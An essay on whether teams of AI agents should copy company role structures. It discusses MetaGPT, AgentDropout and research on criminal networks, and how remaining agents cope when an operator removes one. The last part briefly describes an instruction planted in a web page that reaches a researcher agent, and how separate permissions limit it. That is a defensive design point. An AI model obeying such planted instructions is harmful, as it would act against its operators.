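GPT-4 was the only language model in the study, and it is now several generations old. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the weaknesses may extend to other agents that plan, reflect and keep memories, but humans' lead over current models may be smaller or gone.

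### Should agent teams copy firms?

Many designers borrow roles from companies. MetaGPT, which Huang and colleagues tested, has a product manager and an engineer. Wang and colleagues based AgentDropout on the idea from management research that effective teams change their members' roles to suit the task. Familiar roles also make removal easier to plan, since an operator who stops the tester knows at once that testing has stopped.

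Van Elteren and colleagues argue that their findings on criminal networks reflect how adaptive networks generally respond to disruption, and that the same principles could help people design resilient businesses. If they are right, an operator who removes an AI agent should expect the remaining agents to reorganise, as people would.

The success of AgentDropout is weak evidence for the comparison, because the full team may have had more agents than it needed. The model of criminal networks depends on people weighing risks and choosing their contacts, which agents don't do if their links are fixed and they don't know about an arrest.

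Copying a firm's structure may also make a team of agents more fragile. Companies divide work partly because people have limited time and different training. Five agents running on the same model have the same training, so giving each a separate role doesn't necessarily add any skill, but it does mean that losing any one of the five could stop the work.

Separate roles are still useful when they come with separate permissions. If a researcher agent can read web pages but can't install software, an instruction planted in a page has to get past another agent before it does any damage. This benefit doesn't depend on agents behaving like employees, but a plan that relies on the remaining agents to notice and fill a gap does, so the operator should test that plan by removing an agent.
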